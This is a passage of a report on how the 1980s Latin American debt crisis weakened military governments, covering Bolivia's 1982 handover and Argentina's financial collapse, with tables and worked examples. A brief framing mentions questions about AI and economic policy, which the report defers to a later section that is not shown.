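# Economic crisis and the 1980s Latin American transitions from military rule

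## How the debt crisis reached military governments

Between 1982 and 1985, military governments in Bolivia, Argentina, Uruguay and Brazil handed power to civilians during Latin America's worst economic slump since the 1930s. An elected government loses votes in a slump, but officers who can ban parties, break strikes and imprison their critics have no obvious need to step down because output has fallen. Chile's military government went through the same slump and stayed in power until 1990.

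This history raises two questions about AI. The first is whether such crises would be rarer if AI systems set budgets, interest rates and exchange rates. The second is whether a ruler who no longer needed the population to work or fight would react to a crisis at all. The report discusses both after the cases, because the answers depend on how a slump weakened these governments.

In a military government, the armed forces rule as an institution and senior officers share in decisions. This differs from a personalist regime, where one leader controls offices and policy, as in Paraguay in the same years. Withdrawal means that the military hands government over to civilians, whether it is forced to or negotiates the handover.

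### Why officers took power

Military officers seized power in Brazil in 1964 and in Argentina in 1966. Chile and Uruguay followed in 1973, and Argentina's armed forces took over again in 1976 after three years of civilian government. Few social scientists had expected this. According to modernisation theory, then the leading account of political development, industry and democracy tend to develop together, and these countries were among the most industrialised in the region. A working group at the Social Science Research Council in New York estimated that Brazil and Argentina alone produced roughly three quarters of South America's industrial output.

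Economic trouble helped bring the military to power. In *Reflections on the Patterns of Change in the Bureaucratic-Authoritarian State*, an essay first presented in 1975, the Argentine political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell described the coups as a reaction to the growing political activity of workers and the lower middle class. Other classes saw that activity as a threat, especially after the Cuban Revolution. Inflation was also rising, output and investment were falling, and countries faced capital flight and balance-of-payments deficits. The officers promised to restore order and revive the economy.

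O'Donnell called the result the bureaucratic-authoritarian state and gave it five defining traits. People reach high office after careers in large organisations, such as the armed forces, the civil service and big private firms. The state shuts workers and their allies out of politics, partly by repression and partly by controlling the unions from above. It also shuts them out economically, postponing any hope of a larger share. Senior officials treat social and political disputes as technical problems to settle among themselves. Finally, this kind of state corresponds to a stage of industrial growth called "deepening", in which a country that already makes its own consumer goods tries to make the machinery and materials needed to produce them.

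The claim about deepening has held up least well. The SSRC group pointed out that the four countries were at quite different levels of industrialisation, and that their governments' economic policies were less coherent than they had first appeared. Much of the rest survived, and Collier (2001), in *Bureaucratic Authoritarianism*, still described these governments as rule by the military as an institution, often with generals taking turns in the presidency, technocratic in style and, in most cases, more repressive than anything the region had seen before. Bolivia was never one of the four standard examples, so the label fits only three of the four military withdrawals.

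A government like this was exposed when growth stopped, mainly because it had little else to offer. It could not point to a free election. According to the SSRC group, it also had no elaborate ideology and little interest in mobilising followers, and was content with apathetic acceptance, which was easier to keep while incomes were rising. Its technocrats had also chosen the measures by which they wanted to be judged. *Bureaucratic-Authoritarianism Revisited* summarises O'Donnell as arguing that they designed policy to maximise a "biased set of indicators" of economic performance. When those indicators worsened, the government was failing by the standards it had set for itself.

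The military also promised order, but people value order less once the threat has passed. In O'Donnell's account, relief from that threat is about the only benefit that many of a coup's early supporters receive. State employees and small business owners see their incomes fall, and the new government seems to favour foreign capital over even large domestic industrialists. Wage controls and restrictions on unions, meant partly to attract foreign investors, make the programme depend on money from abroad. The officers' claim to rule therefore rested on funding that lenders in New York and London could cut off.

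O'Donnell argued that none of this makes a government fall by itself. Disappointed supporters have to recognise their discontent, organise it, and find allies among the workers whose activity had frightened them before the coup. This takes longer where that fear was greater, because the relief lasts longer and repression has done more damage to the unions and parties that could lead a challenge. Of his cases, fear was greatest in Chile before the 1973 coup and least in Argentina before the 1966 coup. He made the argument well before the debt crisis, so the Chilean regime's later endurance is some evidence for it.

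### Oil money and floating-rate loans

Much of the money Latin America borrowed in the 1970s began as payment for oil. Two large jumps in the oil price left exporters with more dollars than they could spend and many Latin American importers with too few. The exporters deposited their surplus in large Western banks, which lent it to Latin America with the US government's encouragement. Sims and Romero, in *Latin American Debt Crisis of the 1980s*, a short history for the US Federal Reserve, put the region's total outstanding debt at $29 billion at the end of 1970, $159 billion at the end of 1978 and $327 billion in 1982.

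The form of the loans mattered as much as the amount. Banks generally lent in syndicates, in which many smaller banks relied on the judgement of a few big ones. The loans had floating interest rates, which moved with market rates over the life of the loan. The rate was usually LIBOR, the rate at which banks in London lent to one another for three or six months, plus a margin of one or two percentage points. Because the banks funded the loans with short-term money, they would have lost money on fixed-rate loans when market rates rose. Bértola and Ocampo (2012), in *Latin America's Debt Crisis and "Lost Decade"*, point out that floating rates shifted this risk onto the borrowers.

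For a while, the borrowers had little reason to worry about their debts. Bértola and Ocampo estimate that the interest rate on the region's debt, after inflation, moved between minus 1 and 2 per cent from 1975 to 1980. Export prices were high. Borrowing on those terms to build industry was not obviously reckless, and investment rose to about a quarter of output, although some of it went into expensive projects of little use. Bértola and Ocampo think the later risks were very hard to foresee, but Arthur Burns, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, criticised the banks in 1977 for taking on too much risk in their lending to poor countries.

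In 1979 the new Federal Reserve chairman, Paul Volcker, set out to end US inflation. US short-term interest rates rose from 9.5 per cent in August 1979 to more than 16 per cent in May 1981, according to *The Crisis Erupts*, from the official history of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that run short of foreign currency.

Suppose a country owes $40 billion at floating rates and exports goods worth $8 billion a year. If the interest rate rises from 8 to 16 per cent, its yearly interest rises from $3.2 billion to $6.4 billion, or from 40 to 80 per cent of its export earnings, even without new borrowing. The remaining $1.6 billion has to cover all its imports and any repayment of principal. If exports then fall to $7 billion, interest takes 91 per cent of export earnings.

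Exports slipped as high interest rates helped push the industrial countries into recession in 1981 and 1982. The volume of those countries' imports from developing countries fell by 8.6 per cent a year, and raw-material prices dropped. The dollar, in which most of the debt was payable, rose by a quarter against other currencies between 1980 and 1982. One estimate in the IMF history combines the two main blows, higher interest rates and lower export prices, by adjusting interest rates for changes in the prices that debtors received for their exports. The real rate calculated this way for capital-importing developing countries averaged minus 5.3 per cent in 1978–80 and plus 17.8 per cent in 1981–82. The amount of coffee or copper needed to repay a debt had therefore been shrinking on its own until 1980, and afterwards it grew very fast.

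### Mexico's announcement and the halt in lending

Before the banks stopped lending, they grew nervous and lent for shorter periods, which made things worse because more of the debt then fell due at once. More than half of Mexico's new public borrowing in 1981 was short-term, according to the IMF's *The Mexican Crisis*, and a large block of repayments was due in August 1982. That month Mexico's finance minister, Jesús Silva Herzog, told officials in Washington that the country could no longer service its debt of about $80 billion. The IMF's *Crisis and Strategy* gives the conventional starting date of the crisis as 20 August, when he told bankers in New York.

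Many banks now stopped new lending abroad and tried to collect what they could. Such a halt hurts even a country that has managed its affairs tolerably well. Governments had been repaying old loans with new ones, as governments and large companies normally do, and without new loans they had to make the whole repayment from export earnings. Bértola and Ocampo measure the damage by net resource transfers, the capital coming into the region minus the interest and dividends going out. These went from a net inflow of 2 or 3 per cent of Latin America's output a year to a net outflow of about 6 per cent. The swing cost the region the equivalent of 8 or 9 per cent of its output, and output fell most sharply in 1983.

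Latin America's exports held their purchasing power much better in the 1980s than in the 1930s, so trade alone cannot explain why recovery took so long in the 1980s. Bértola and Ocampo attribute the slow recovery to debt. In the 1930s most of the region's debtors defaulted, and by 1937 income per person had passed its earlier level. In the 1980s creditor governments and international agencies pressed debtors not to declare default, and income per person did not recover until 1994. Creditors had reason to press them, because an open default by several big debtors could have wiped out the nine largest US money-centre banks. By 1982 these banks held Latin American debt equal to 176 per cent of their capital, on Sims and Romero's figures.

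The rescue therefore relied on rescheduling, in which commercial banks agreed to postpone repayments. The IMF and other official lenders supplied enough new money for the debtor to pay its interest, but not the principal. In exchange, the debtor government promised to close its budget deficit and reform its economy so that it would import less and export more. But Sims and Romero write that many governments kept the subsidies to state companies and instead cut roads, health and schools, or froze wages and dismissed public employees.

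The people affected by those measures could see who had signed them. In *The Politics of Stabilization and Structural Adjustment*, the political scientists Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman (1989) list the steps most likely to set off spontaneous protest: devaluation, higher fuel prices that raise electricity bills and bus fares, and the end of food subsidies. An adjustment programme can easily contain all of them. But Haggard and Kaufman caution that a riot that follows a programme was not necessarily caused by it, because governments adopt these programmes when they are already in trouble, and that trouble might have brought people into the streets anyway. They are less guarded about the outcome, writing that in a number of Latin American countries the "economic crisis has delegitimated military governance."

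The political damage to military governments depended a good deal on whom people blamed for the crisis, and economists disagree about who was responsible. Roger Ferguson, a former governor of the Federal Reserve, stressed the debtors' own policies, including heavy foreign borrowing and unsustainable exchange rates. Bértola and Ocampo put less weight on domestic policy. They note that the crisis struck tightly regulated Brazil as well as the more liberalised economies of Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, which is hard to explain by any single domestic mistake. They quote the economist Carlos Díaz-Alejandro, who thought that neither the outside shock nor bad policy could have done so much harm alone. His view seems the fairest, because all the debtors faced the same rise in interest rates, while the depth of each crash depended on how much the country had borrowed, how fragile its banks were and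 what its government had done with the exchange rate. Officers could blame Washington for the rate rise, but it was harder for them to avoid blame for the rest, since in most of these countries they had been in charge when the loans arrived.

### How an exchange-rate anchor fails

Several governments in the region had used the exchange rate to fight inflation, and this policy turned a bad recession into a financial collapse. Under such a policy, a government fixes the price of the dollar or publishes a timetable of small devaluations, known in the southern countries as a *tablita*. Import prices become predictable, and local producers who compete with imports cannot raise their own prices much faster than import prices rise. If everyone believes the timetable, unions and firms moderate their wage and price demands, and inflation falls towards the announced rate of devaluation.

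The trouble is that many prices face no foreign competition. Rents, haircuts, school fees and bus fares go on rising, and wages often follow last year's inflation. Suppose that over some period home prices rise by 80 per cent, foreign prices by 10 per cent and the dollar by only 40 per cent. A home-made product that cost 100 pesos now costs 180. If the dollar went from 10 pesos to 14, the price of that product in dollars has gone from $10 to $12.86. The foreign equivalent has gone from $10 to $11. Home goods have become about 17 per cent dearer than foreign ones:

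1.80 ÷ (1.40 × 1.10) ≈ 1.17

Economists call this real appreciation, meaning that a country's prices rise relative to foreign prices when both are measured in the same currency. Shoppers switch to imports. Exporters' costs rise faster than their earnings, and some stop exporting.

Borrowing in dollars, however, starts to look cheap. A firm that borrows at 16 per cent over the same period owes about 62 per cent more in pesos than it received, once interest and the dollar's rise are included. If its own prices have risen by 80 per cent, its debt has fallen relative to those prices. Every firm that trusts the timetable therefore has a reason to borrow abroad, as does every bank that can borrow dollars from foreigners and lend them at home. These loans pay for the extra imports, so the policy looks successful for longer than it should.

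When dollars stop flowing in, importers and debtors want more foreign currency than the country earns. The central bank sells its reserves to hold the exchange rate, and people who understand the figures move their savings abroad before the currency falls. Suppose the government then stops defending the rate and the price of a dollar doubles from 14 pesos to 28. A firm that owes $1 million now owes 28 million pesos instead of 14 million, while its sales in pesos are no higher and, in a recession, probably lower. When enough firms stop paying, the banks that lent to them also fail, and the state usually covers the losses. In Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, the fiscal cost of the banking collapses reached as much as 40 or 50 per cent of a year's output, according to Bértola and Ocampo.

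Mexico's central bank stopped supporting the peso in February 1982. Within a week the currency had lost more than 40 per cent of its value in dollars, which raised the peso cost of dollar debts by at least two thirds. The country's largest conglomerate, the Alfa group, soon defaulted on principal payments on $2.3 billion owed to foreign banks, partly because of the devaluation, according to the IMF history.

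Devaluation also hit the state's budget. A treasury that collects taxes in pesos and owes dollars needs far more pesos to make its debt payments after the currency falls. Governments that owned oil or mineral exporters had some protection, since those companies earned dollars. The others had to raise taxes, cut spending or print money, and the printing helps explain why inflation took off after the debt crisis began. Bértola and Ocampo treat the decade's great inflations as a result of the crisis, not its cause. Inflation that high hurts people whom a bank failure might not, because it reduces the value of wages and small savings every week.

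### From crisis to breakdown

Economic crisis here means a sharp fall in economic performance that does not correct itself, seen in low growth, high inflation or both. *Economic Crisis and Regime Breakdown* (Krishnarajan 2018), a Danish doctoral dissertation in political science, divides the path from such a crisis to the fall of a military government into four steps: crisis, dissatisfaction, challenge and breakdown.

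In the crisis, people lose income, jobs or savings, and business owners' profits shrink. Dissatisfaction means that they turn against the regime itself, not just the state of the economy. This does not always follow, because people may instead blame speculators, foreign creditors or a neighbouring country, and a government that controls the press can encourage this. A challenge is an attempt to change who rules by going outside the regime's own procedures, through mass protest, an uprising, civil war or a coup. Visible discontent makes a challenge easier because each person has more reason to expect others to join in. Breakdown comes if the regime cannot resist the challenge. In a dictatorship, breakdown means that the small group that makes the main decisions loses power, so one general replacing another under the same command would not count.

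Krishnarajan illustrates the chain with the Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos. Economic crises between 1983 and 1986 closed businesses and put people out of work. Corruption and the Marcos family's conspicuous luxury made it easy for people to connect their hardship with those in power. Repeated protests led to the "People Power Revolution" of 1986, which brought down the dictatorship.

This chain can be used to assess each Latin American country, because a regime can survive at any step. The public may blame someone else, blame the government but stay home out of fear, or protest and lose. The chain is harder to apply to military governments, for two reasons. First, officers are both the government and one of the groups whose loyalty it needs, so a slump that cuts military budgets and divides the high command can weaken the regime from within, where outsiders see little of it. Second, Krishnarajan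 does not count elections and referendums as challenges, since they run through the regime's own institutions. Much of the pressure on the officers in Uruguay and Brazil came through votes and negotiation, so a strict reading of the third step would miss some of it.

The order of events also needs checking in every case because, as Krishnarajan notes, political instability can itself cause an economic crisis. For example, savers who expect a government to fall send their money abroad, which drains the reserves and brings on the devaluation they feared. If the officers had begun to negotiate their exit before the economy turned down, the slump can at most have changed the date or the terms of their departure.

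## Bolivia: the handover of 1982

Bolivia's military was the first of the four to give up power, in October 1982, but it had tried to leave before. General Hugo Banzer called elections in 1978. Two years of failed votes and coups followed, and in July 1980 the army took full control again during a currency crisis. Any economic explanation therefore has to account for the army's return in 1980 as well as its departure in 1982.

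### Banzer's borrowed growth

Banzer seized power in August 1971 and held it for seven years, a long time by Bolivian standards. *Bolivia's Economic Crisis* (Morales and Sachs 1989) puts output growth in those years at 5.4 per cent a year, more than twice the average for 1952 to 1985. High export prices and loans from foreign banks helped. The state's medium- and long-term foreign debt rose from $482 million in 1970 to $2.2 billion in 1980, mostly under Banzer. Some of the loans paid for pipeline gas exports to Argentina, which earned money, but others enriched the government's friends. Between 1972 and 1975 the state Agricultural Bank lent tens of millions of dollars to a few large cotton growers around Santa Cruz, the eastern city where Banzer had most support. The growers defaulted, and the bank never tried to collect.

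Bolivia's economy began to weaken before Banzer left office. *The History of Bolivia*, by Kehoe, Machicado and Peres-Cajías, shows output per working-age person falling after 1977. The government had kept the peso fixed to the dollar since 1973, which caused it to appreciate steadily in real terms. Net foreign reserves, which had reached 8.1 per cent of output in 1974, started to fall in 1978. By 1979 they were negative, meaning that the central bank owed more foreign currency than it held.

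Banzer's political troubles were only partly economic. In *Bolivia 1980-1981*, a study from May 1982, Dunkerley starts the story with a hunger strike by the wives of four jailed miners in December 1977. Within two weeks it had so much popular support that Banzer had to concede most of its demands, including an amnesty. The Carter administration was also pressing for elections, and many officers resented the hold Banzer's personal following had over the army.

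Three elections in three years failed to produce a lasting government. Banzer's side rigged the first, in July 1978, so openly that its candidate, General Juan Pereda, could not take office on the result and staged a coup instead. Reformist officers removed Pereda that November and held a largely honest vote in 1979. Hernán Siles Zuazo, a former president who now led a left-wing alliance, won 31.22 per cent, and another former president, Víctor Paz Estenssoro, won 31.13. Congress settled on an interim president, whom Colonel Alberto Natusch overthrew on 1 November. Miners and peasants brought the country to a halt, the United States cut off aid, and Natusch gave up power after sixteen days.

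The next interim president, Lidia Gueiler, devalued the peso by 25 per cent to satisfy the IMF. Peasants blocked the roads in protest, but the union confederation, the Central Obrera Boliviana (COB), held its members back to protect civilian rule. In June 1980 Siles won the election with nearly twice Paz's vote. On 17 July, before Siles could take office, the army commander, General Luis García Meza, seized power.

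### García Meza's government runs out of money

García Meza wanted a government like those of Chile and Argentina, and said it might last twenty years. Paramilitary squads, some of them Argentine, used ambulances to reach their targets in La Paz, and captured or killed the leaders who might have organised a general strike. The army took three weeks to gain control of the mines and had to use aircraft.

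This government was involved in the cocaine trade from the start. Dunkerley finds convincing evidence that the established traffickers backed the coup because they expected Siles to work with the US drug agency and remove their protectors in the army. The interior minister, Colonel Luis Arce Gómez, levied unofficial taxes on the trade and sold protection. By 1981 cocaine production was worth an estimated $2 billion a year, making it the country's largest source of foreign currency. The trade made many officers rich but did not cover the state's wage bill.

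The government also lost its credit abroad because of the connection. Carter's officials boycotted García Meza for overthrowing an elected government, and Reagan's kept up the boycott because of cocaine. According to Dunkerley, Washington held up badly needed IMF loans for fifteen months. Commercial banks stopped lending and agreed to an emergency rescheduling, on which Bolivia soon defaulted. Argentina's military government made two important loans, but hardly anyone else would help. Meanwhile, rich Bolivians were sending their savings abroad. Morales and Sachs put the unexplained outflow at $590 million over 1980 and 1981, about a tenth of a year's output.

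The figures below show the result. The debt and loan figures come from Morales and Sachs, and the tax figures come from Dunkerley's *Political Transition and Economic Stabilisation* (1990).

| | 1980 | 1981 | 1982 | 1983 | 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public foreign debt (% of output) | 78 | 89 | 103 | 112 | 116 |
| Net new foreign loans ($ million) | 342 | 263 | 89 | −18 | 61 |
| Interest paid abroad ($ million) | 164 | 171 | 181 | 173 | 201 |
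| New loans minus interest (% of output) | 6.2 | 3.1 | −3.4 | −6.9 | −5.1 |
| Tax revenue (% of output) | 9.6 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 3.3 |

Kehoe and colleagues give a much lower debt ratio for 1981, 45 per cent, but put it at 100 per cent in 1982. They attribute most of the rise to the falling peso.

By January 1981 the state was three months behind on its employees' salaries. That month the government froze wages and ended subsidies on fuel and many foods, which saved it about $200 million. The private mine owners complained that the measures would raise their costs by half. The COB, though illegal, called a 48-hour general strike that won wide support. The government concluded that it could not risk a devaluation as well, so the peso stayed overvalued and the reserves kept falling.

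In August 1981 savers were moving about $3.5 million abroad every day, according to Dunkerley, and inflation had passed 50 per cent a year. Most state companies had not paid their workers since May. The IMF signalled that it would not lend until the army agreed on a single president willing to devalue.

### Who turned against the officers

The unions and the left had never supported García Meza, so the first people to desert him came from the right. In November 1980 the church, conservative advisers and two garrison commanders stopped a security law that would have let Arce's paramilitaries act unchecked. In January 1981 those paramilitaries executed eight leaders of a left-wing party, one of them a general's son, which turned much of the urban middle class against the government. In February business and farming interests in Santa Cruz, angry at losing part of their oil royalties, shut the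 city down for a day, and the local garrison did not intervene. García Meza dismissed Arce two weeks later.

Business and the right-wing parties broke with the government that spring. Banzer, who now led the main conservative party, visited Washington and then withdrew his support. In April his allies among the mine owners won control of the national business confederation, which until then had formally approved of the government's economic measures. Freedom House notes that by 1981 the confederation had joined the COB in calling for rapid democratisation.

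The army split around the same time. Senior cadets mutinied in March when Arce became their commander. In May a newspaper reported that all three members of the junta had a private, illegal contract to mine semi-precious stones, and a parachute officer attempted two coups over it. The army commander tried to remove García Meza in June and failed, after officers in La Paz took large bribes to change sides. On 3 August the garrisons of the south, east and north rebelled along with the navy, and García Meza resigned within a day. The church mediated before the two sides could fight. A new junta took over, and in September its army member, General Celso Torrelio, became sole president.

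The unions were the last to recover. Between November 1981 and February 1982 three strikes spread from the Huanuni tin mine and forced Torrelio to recognise an independent union there and raise wages. In February the government finally devalued, raising the price of a dollar by 76 per cent, but union resistance kept it from imposing a general wage freeze. By then Torrelio had promised elections for 1983.

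### September 1982

García Meza's faction tried to return to power in July 1982. The high command replaced Torrelio with General Guido Vildoso, whose task, according to the Library of Congress' *Transition to Democracy*, was to lead the country back to democratic rule. The officers had therefore decided to give up power before the general strike of September. The strike affected how soon they left and on what terms.

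According to Swarthmore College, civilian groups at a church-sponsored meeting had proposed recalling the Congress elected in 1980 and letting it choose Siles. That would spare the country another election. The military accepted on 17 September. The Library of Congress describes a strike that brought Bolivia close to civil war, but The Christian Science Monitor's *Bolivian military rulers to bring back democracy* (1982) reported that the unions called it off after a day, once they had the army's promise.

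Siles would have preferred a new election, which might have given him a majority in Congress. But the right wanted the 1980 result to stand, and so did one of his own coalition partners, whose slogan was that hunger does not wait. Dunkerley points out that the conservative parties wanted the left to take office first once military rule was clearly finished. When Siles became president on 10 October, prices had risen by 308 per cent in twelve months. Output fell by 8.7 per cent in 1982, after a fall of 0.9 per cent in 1981.

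The economy seems to have played a limited part in these events. The reserves had run out by 1979, but officers still seized power in 1980. García Meza fell in a year when output barely shrank. The rebels of August 1981 did demand an emergency economic plan, but most of their grievances concerned cocaine, corruption and the treatment of fellow officers, and a 68 per cent budget increase earlier that year had done little to quiet the army. The halt in bank lending that followed Mexico's announcement came too late to matter much, since it preceded the officers' decision by only four weeks and Bolivia had lost its bank credit long before.

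However, corruption did much of its damage by cutting off funds. The United States withheld loans because of cocaine, and without loans the treasury could not pay its workers, which gave them good reason to strike. Isolation and economic ruin are therefore hard to separate as causes. The economy probably mattered more after García Meza had gone. Torrelio kept the most notorious officers in the background and restored relations with the United States, but he could not afford to placate the unions while income was collapsing. By then, cocaine and factional fighting had left the army too divided to repeat the repression of 1980. The slump gave the army's later presidents no chance to recover, and after its defeat in the Falklands War the Argentine military could not help the hardliners.

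### The hyperinflation came afterwards

The hyperinflation for which economists best know Bolivia began after the officers had left power, so it cannot have driven them out. By the usual definition, hyperinflation begins when prices rise by more than 50 per cent in a month, a rate that would multiply them about 130-fold in a year. Morales and Sachs date its start to May 1984, and the monthly series that Dunkerley prints first passes 50 per cent in April. By then Siles had been president for a year and a half. The 308 per cent inflation of the officers' last year averaged about 12 per cent a month, which was painful enough to feed the protests of 1982.

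The officers left behind the main cause of the hyperinflation. As the table shows, Bolivia received foreign money worth 6.2 per cent of its output in 1980 but was paying out 3.4 per cent by 1982. The treasury covered the shortfall by printing money. Morales and Sachs find that printing jumped in mid-1982, months before Siles took office, and stayed at about 12 per cent of output a year until late 1985.

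Steady printing led to accelerating inflation partly because inflation eroded tax revenue. Suppose a firm owes 100 pesos in tax and pays three months late. At 12 per cent inflation a month, the treasury receives money worth 71 of the original pesos. At 50 per cent a month, it receives 30. Customs duties shrank even faster, because officials calculated them at the official exchange rate. In July 1985 a dollar cost 67,000 pesos officially and about 885,000 on the black market, so a duty brought in roughly a thirteenth of what it would have at the black-market rate. Central government revenue fell from more than 9 per cent of output in 1980 to 1.3 per cent in the first nine months of 1985.

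People also became less willing to hold pesos, so prices had to rise faster for the government to buy the same goods with new notes. Siles's government made this worse in November 1982, when it converted dollar debts and deposits into pesos at 145 to the dollar and devalued to 196 two days later. Savers turned to the black market. Bank deposits fell from 14.8 per cent of output in 1982 to 4 per cent in 1985, according to Kehoe and colleagues.

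In Morales and Sachs's account, the Siles government could not cut spending as fast as its income fell, but it did not go on a spending spree. Its opponents in Congress rejected new taxes, the unions resisted cuts in pay and jobs, and general strikes ended the last two of its six stabilisation attempts. Foreign creditors were not lenient either. Haggard and Kaufman show that small debtors rescheduled at an average of 1.82 percentage points above LIBOR, compared with 1.41 for the largest. Siles stopped paying the commercial banks in the spring of 1984, but by then tax revenue was so low that the deficit stayed enormous.

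Siles had to call elections early, and Congress chose Paz Estenssoro as the next president. Three weeks after taking office, on 29 August 1985, Paz announced a plan that ended the hyperinflation almost at once. Sellers were by then setting their peso prices by the day's dollar rate, so if the dollar stopped rising, prices would too. The government replaced the official exchange rate with a single market rate and kept it steady by no longer printing money to cover its spending. Instead, it raised the prices that state companies charged, cut their jobs and pay, continued to withhold payment from foreign banks, and sought new foreign aid. A broader tax reform followed in 1986. When the government relaxed its policy at the end of 1985, inflation jumped to 33 per cent in January, and tighter budgets brought it down again.

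The COB called a general strike against the plan, but Paz declared a state of siege and quickly broke the strike. Even with the unions outlawed and some 11,000 paramilitaries under his command, García Meza had not dared to devalue in 1981. Paz could impose far harsher measures because, in Morales and Sachs's view, three years of accelerating inflation had put the new government in a stronger position. Dunkerley adds that the unions and the left had come to share the blame for the chaos.

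## Argentina: financial collapse, a lost war and the elections of 1983

Argentina's military government, which had supplied García Meza with loans and gunmen, gave up power in December 1983, fourteen months after Bolivia's. It had lost a war with Britain in June 1982, which is the usual explanation for its fall. The economy's role is harder to judge than in Bolivia, because the slump began before the war and may have helped cause it.

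### The inflation that brought the officers in

Prices rose by 566 per cent in the twelve months before the armed forces overthrew President Isabel Perón on 24 March 1976. The public deficit had reached 17 per cent of output in 1975, according to *Democratic Breakdown in Argentina, 1976* (Mainwaring 2023). In June of that year a new economy minister doubled the price of the dollar and sharply raised state companies' prices. The unions called a general strike and won pay rises of 60 to 200 per cent, and prices then rose by 35 per cent in July alone. Argentina had six economy ministers in under three years. In February 1976 some 1,200 business associations joined a lockout, which many saw as a call for a coup.

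Mainwaring gives political violence at least as much weight as the economic crisis. The violence killed 1,688 people in 34 months, and right-wing death squads were responsible for most of the deaths. He argues that the crisis itself did less damage than the belief that the government had caused it through ineptitude and could not end it. The coup had wide public support, and the officers were expected to manage the economy better, which people could judge from prices in the shops.

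### Freeing the banks and fixing the dollar

The junta, made up of the commanders of the army, navy and air force, put José Alfredo Martínez de Hoz in charge of the economy, and he stayed for five years. Monthly inflation fell from nearly 40 per cent in March 1976 to under 3 per cent by June, but by the end of the year prices were again rising at 150 to 200 per cent a year, according to *From Martinez de Hoz to Alfonsin* (Dornbusch and de Pablo, 1990). Real wages had already fallen about 60 per cent from their June 1975 peak before the coup, and the junta did little to reverse the fall.

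In June 1977 Martínez de Hoz let banks set their own interest rates on deposits and loans. Until then the state had held rates below inflation, which let it borrow cheaply at savers' expense. Because the central bank guaranteed deposits, savers had little reason to ask what a bank did with their money. They put it in the banks that offered the highest rates, including some that were desperate for cash.

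Inflation was still about 170 per cent in 1978. That December the government published its tablita, under which the dollar would rise by 5.4 per cent in January 1979 and by slightly less each month until August 1981. State wages and prices were to rise by 4 per cent a month. But over 1979 the dollar rose by about 63 per cent and consumer prices by 140 per cent. By Dornbusch and de Pablo's measure, the peso appreciated in real terms by 33 per cent in 1979 and a further 17 per cent in 1980. A narrower measure, the price of home goods relative to imports, rose by only 14 per cent over the two years. Imports still grew by nearly $4 billion in 1980.

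The tablita was very profitable for anyone who could borrow abroad. In the last quarter of 1979 Argentine borrowers paid 23.5 per cent for three months' credit, while the dollar rose by 10.2 per cent. A lender who changed dollars into pesos, lent them at that rate and changed them back had 12 per cent more dollars after three months:

1.235 ÷ 1.102 ≈ 1.12

Interest in New York offset only a small part of this. Firms that had to borrow in pesos were on the losing side of the same trade. If a firm kept rolling over a peso loan, its debt grew by 60 per cent in real terms between late 1979 and mid-1981, and few businesses earn enough to keep up with that.

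Armando Ribas, a Cuban-Argentine economist who wrote for the Buenos Aires financial press, had foreseen the failure. Ocampo (2026) reconstructs his argument in *Monetarismo cum Estatismo*. When the dollar rises slowly, a private exporter has to cut costs or close, but a ministry or a state company can carry on as before. If public spending keeps growing faster than the dollar rises, the state takes a larger share of output, and its borrowing keeps interest rates high. Private firms then have to do all the adjusting, and their losses eventually reach the banks that lent to them. Ribas estimated that the public sector's share had risen from about 30 per cent of output in the early 1970s to about 40 per cent. He saw no point in blaming the central bank or the minister, since only the junta could decide to cut spending.

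Economists still disagree about how much budget deficits contributed to the crash. Buera and Nicolini (2019), in *The Monetary and Fiscal History of Argentina, 1960-2017*, attribute all the country's financial crises in those years to deficits that no government controlled. Powell, in *Discussion of the History of Argentina 2*, partly agrees but thinks this explanation can be taken too far. He stresses the decision to deregulate the banks while supervision was weak, followed by falling export prices and rising US interest rates. The distinction mattered less politically, because the military government was responsible for both the budget and the bank reform.

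### The banks fail and the state takes on their customers' debts

The largest private bank, the Banco de Intercambio Regional, failed on 28 March 1980 with deposits of about $1 billion. Its owner, José Rafael Trozzo, was a friend of Admiral Emilio Massera, the navy's member of the first junta. Euromoney's *The amazing career of Jose Rafael Trozzo* (1980) reported that he was soon in hiding, with a warrant out for his arrest. Three more banks quickly followed. By the middle of 1982, 68 banks and finance companies had failed, including the third, seventh and ninth largest banks, according to Montanaro's *The Banking and Financial System in Argentina* (1990). Thousands of savers lost their deposits despite the guarantee, according to Zicari's *Esos seis meses funestos*, a study of Martínez de Hoz's last months in office.

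These failures came more than two years before Mexico's announcement, while foreign banks were still lending freely. The central bank lost nearly $3 billion of reserves in 1980 and another $3 billion in the first three months of 1981. In October 1980 the junta named General Roberto Viola to succeed President Jorge Videla the following March. Viola would not promise to keep the exchange-rate policy, which made the run worse as savers bought dollars while they were cheap. Martínez de Hoz broke his own timetable in February 1981 with an extra devaluation of 10 per cent, and Viola's minister, Lorenzo Sigaut, devalued by about 30 per cent in April and again in June.

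Firms with dollar debts now wanted to repay them before the peso fell further, which would have used up the remaining reserves. To stop them, the government offered exchange-rate guarantees. If a firm renewed its foreign loan, the state promised to sell it the dollars to repay it later at a fixed price. If the guaranteed price was 10,000 pesos and the dollar stood at 40,000 when a $1 million loan fell due, the state would spend 40 billion pesos on the dollars and collect 10 billion from the firm. The central bank printed the difference, which fed inflation. The state also assumed the foreign debts of failed banks it took over.

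Dornbusch and de Pablo put the public sector's share of the foreign debt at 52 per cent at the end of 1980 and 71.8 per cent at the end of 1983. Applied to their totals, these shares imply that public debt rose from about $14 billion to $32 billion, while private debt stayed near $13 billion. Much of the borrowed money had left the country. Over 1978–82 the foreign debt grew by $26.8 billion and Argentines' private assets abroad by an estimated $23.4 billion. Taxpayers were left owing most of the debt, while people who had moved their savings abroad in time kept their dollars.

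The debt figures in the table come from Dornbusch and de Pablo, though the 1976 figure is calculated from the increase they report up to 1981. The other figures come from the Comisión por la Memoria, an Argentine human-rights body.

| Year | Growth of output (%) | Inflation (%) | Real wages (1975 = 100) | External debt ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | −0.2 | 348 | 66 | about 9 |
| 1977 | 6.0 | 160 | 51 | 9.7 |
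| 1978 | −3.9 | 170 | 54 | 12.5 |
| 1979 | 6.8 | 140 | 58 | 19.0 |
| 1980 | 0.7 | 88 | 66 | 27.2 |
| 1981 | −6.2 | 131 | 62 | 35.7 |
| 1982 | −5.2 | 210 | 54 | 43.6 |
| 1983 | 3.1 | 434 | 64 | 44.8 |

The growth rates imply that output in 1983 was almost exactly the same as in 1975, although the population had grown. A second wage series from the same source shows a better recovery, to 83 per cent of the 1975 level by 1983, but has the same falls in 1976 and in 1981–82. Inflation was lowest in 1980, the year the banks failed.

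### Viola, Galtieri and the parties

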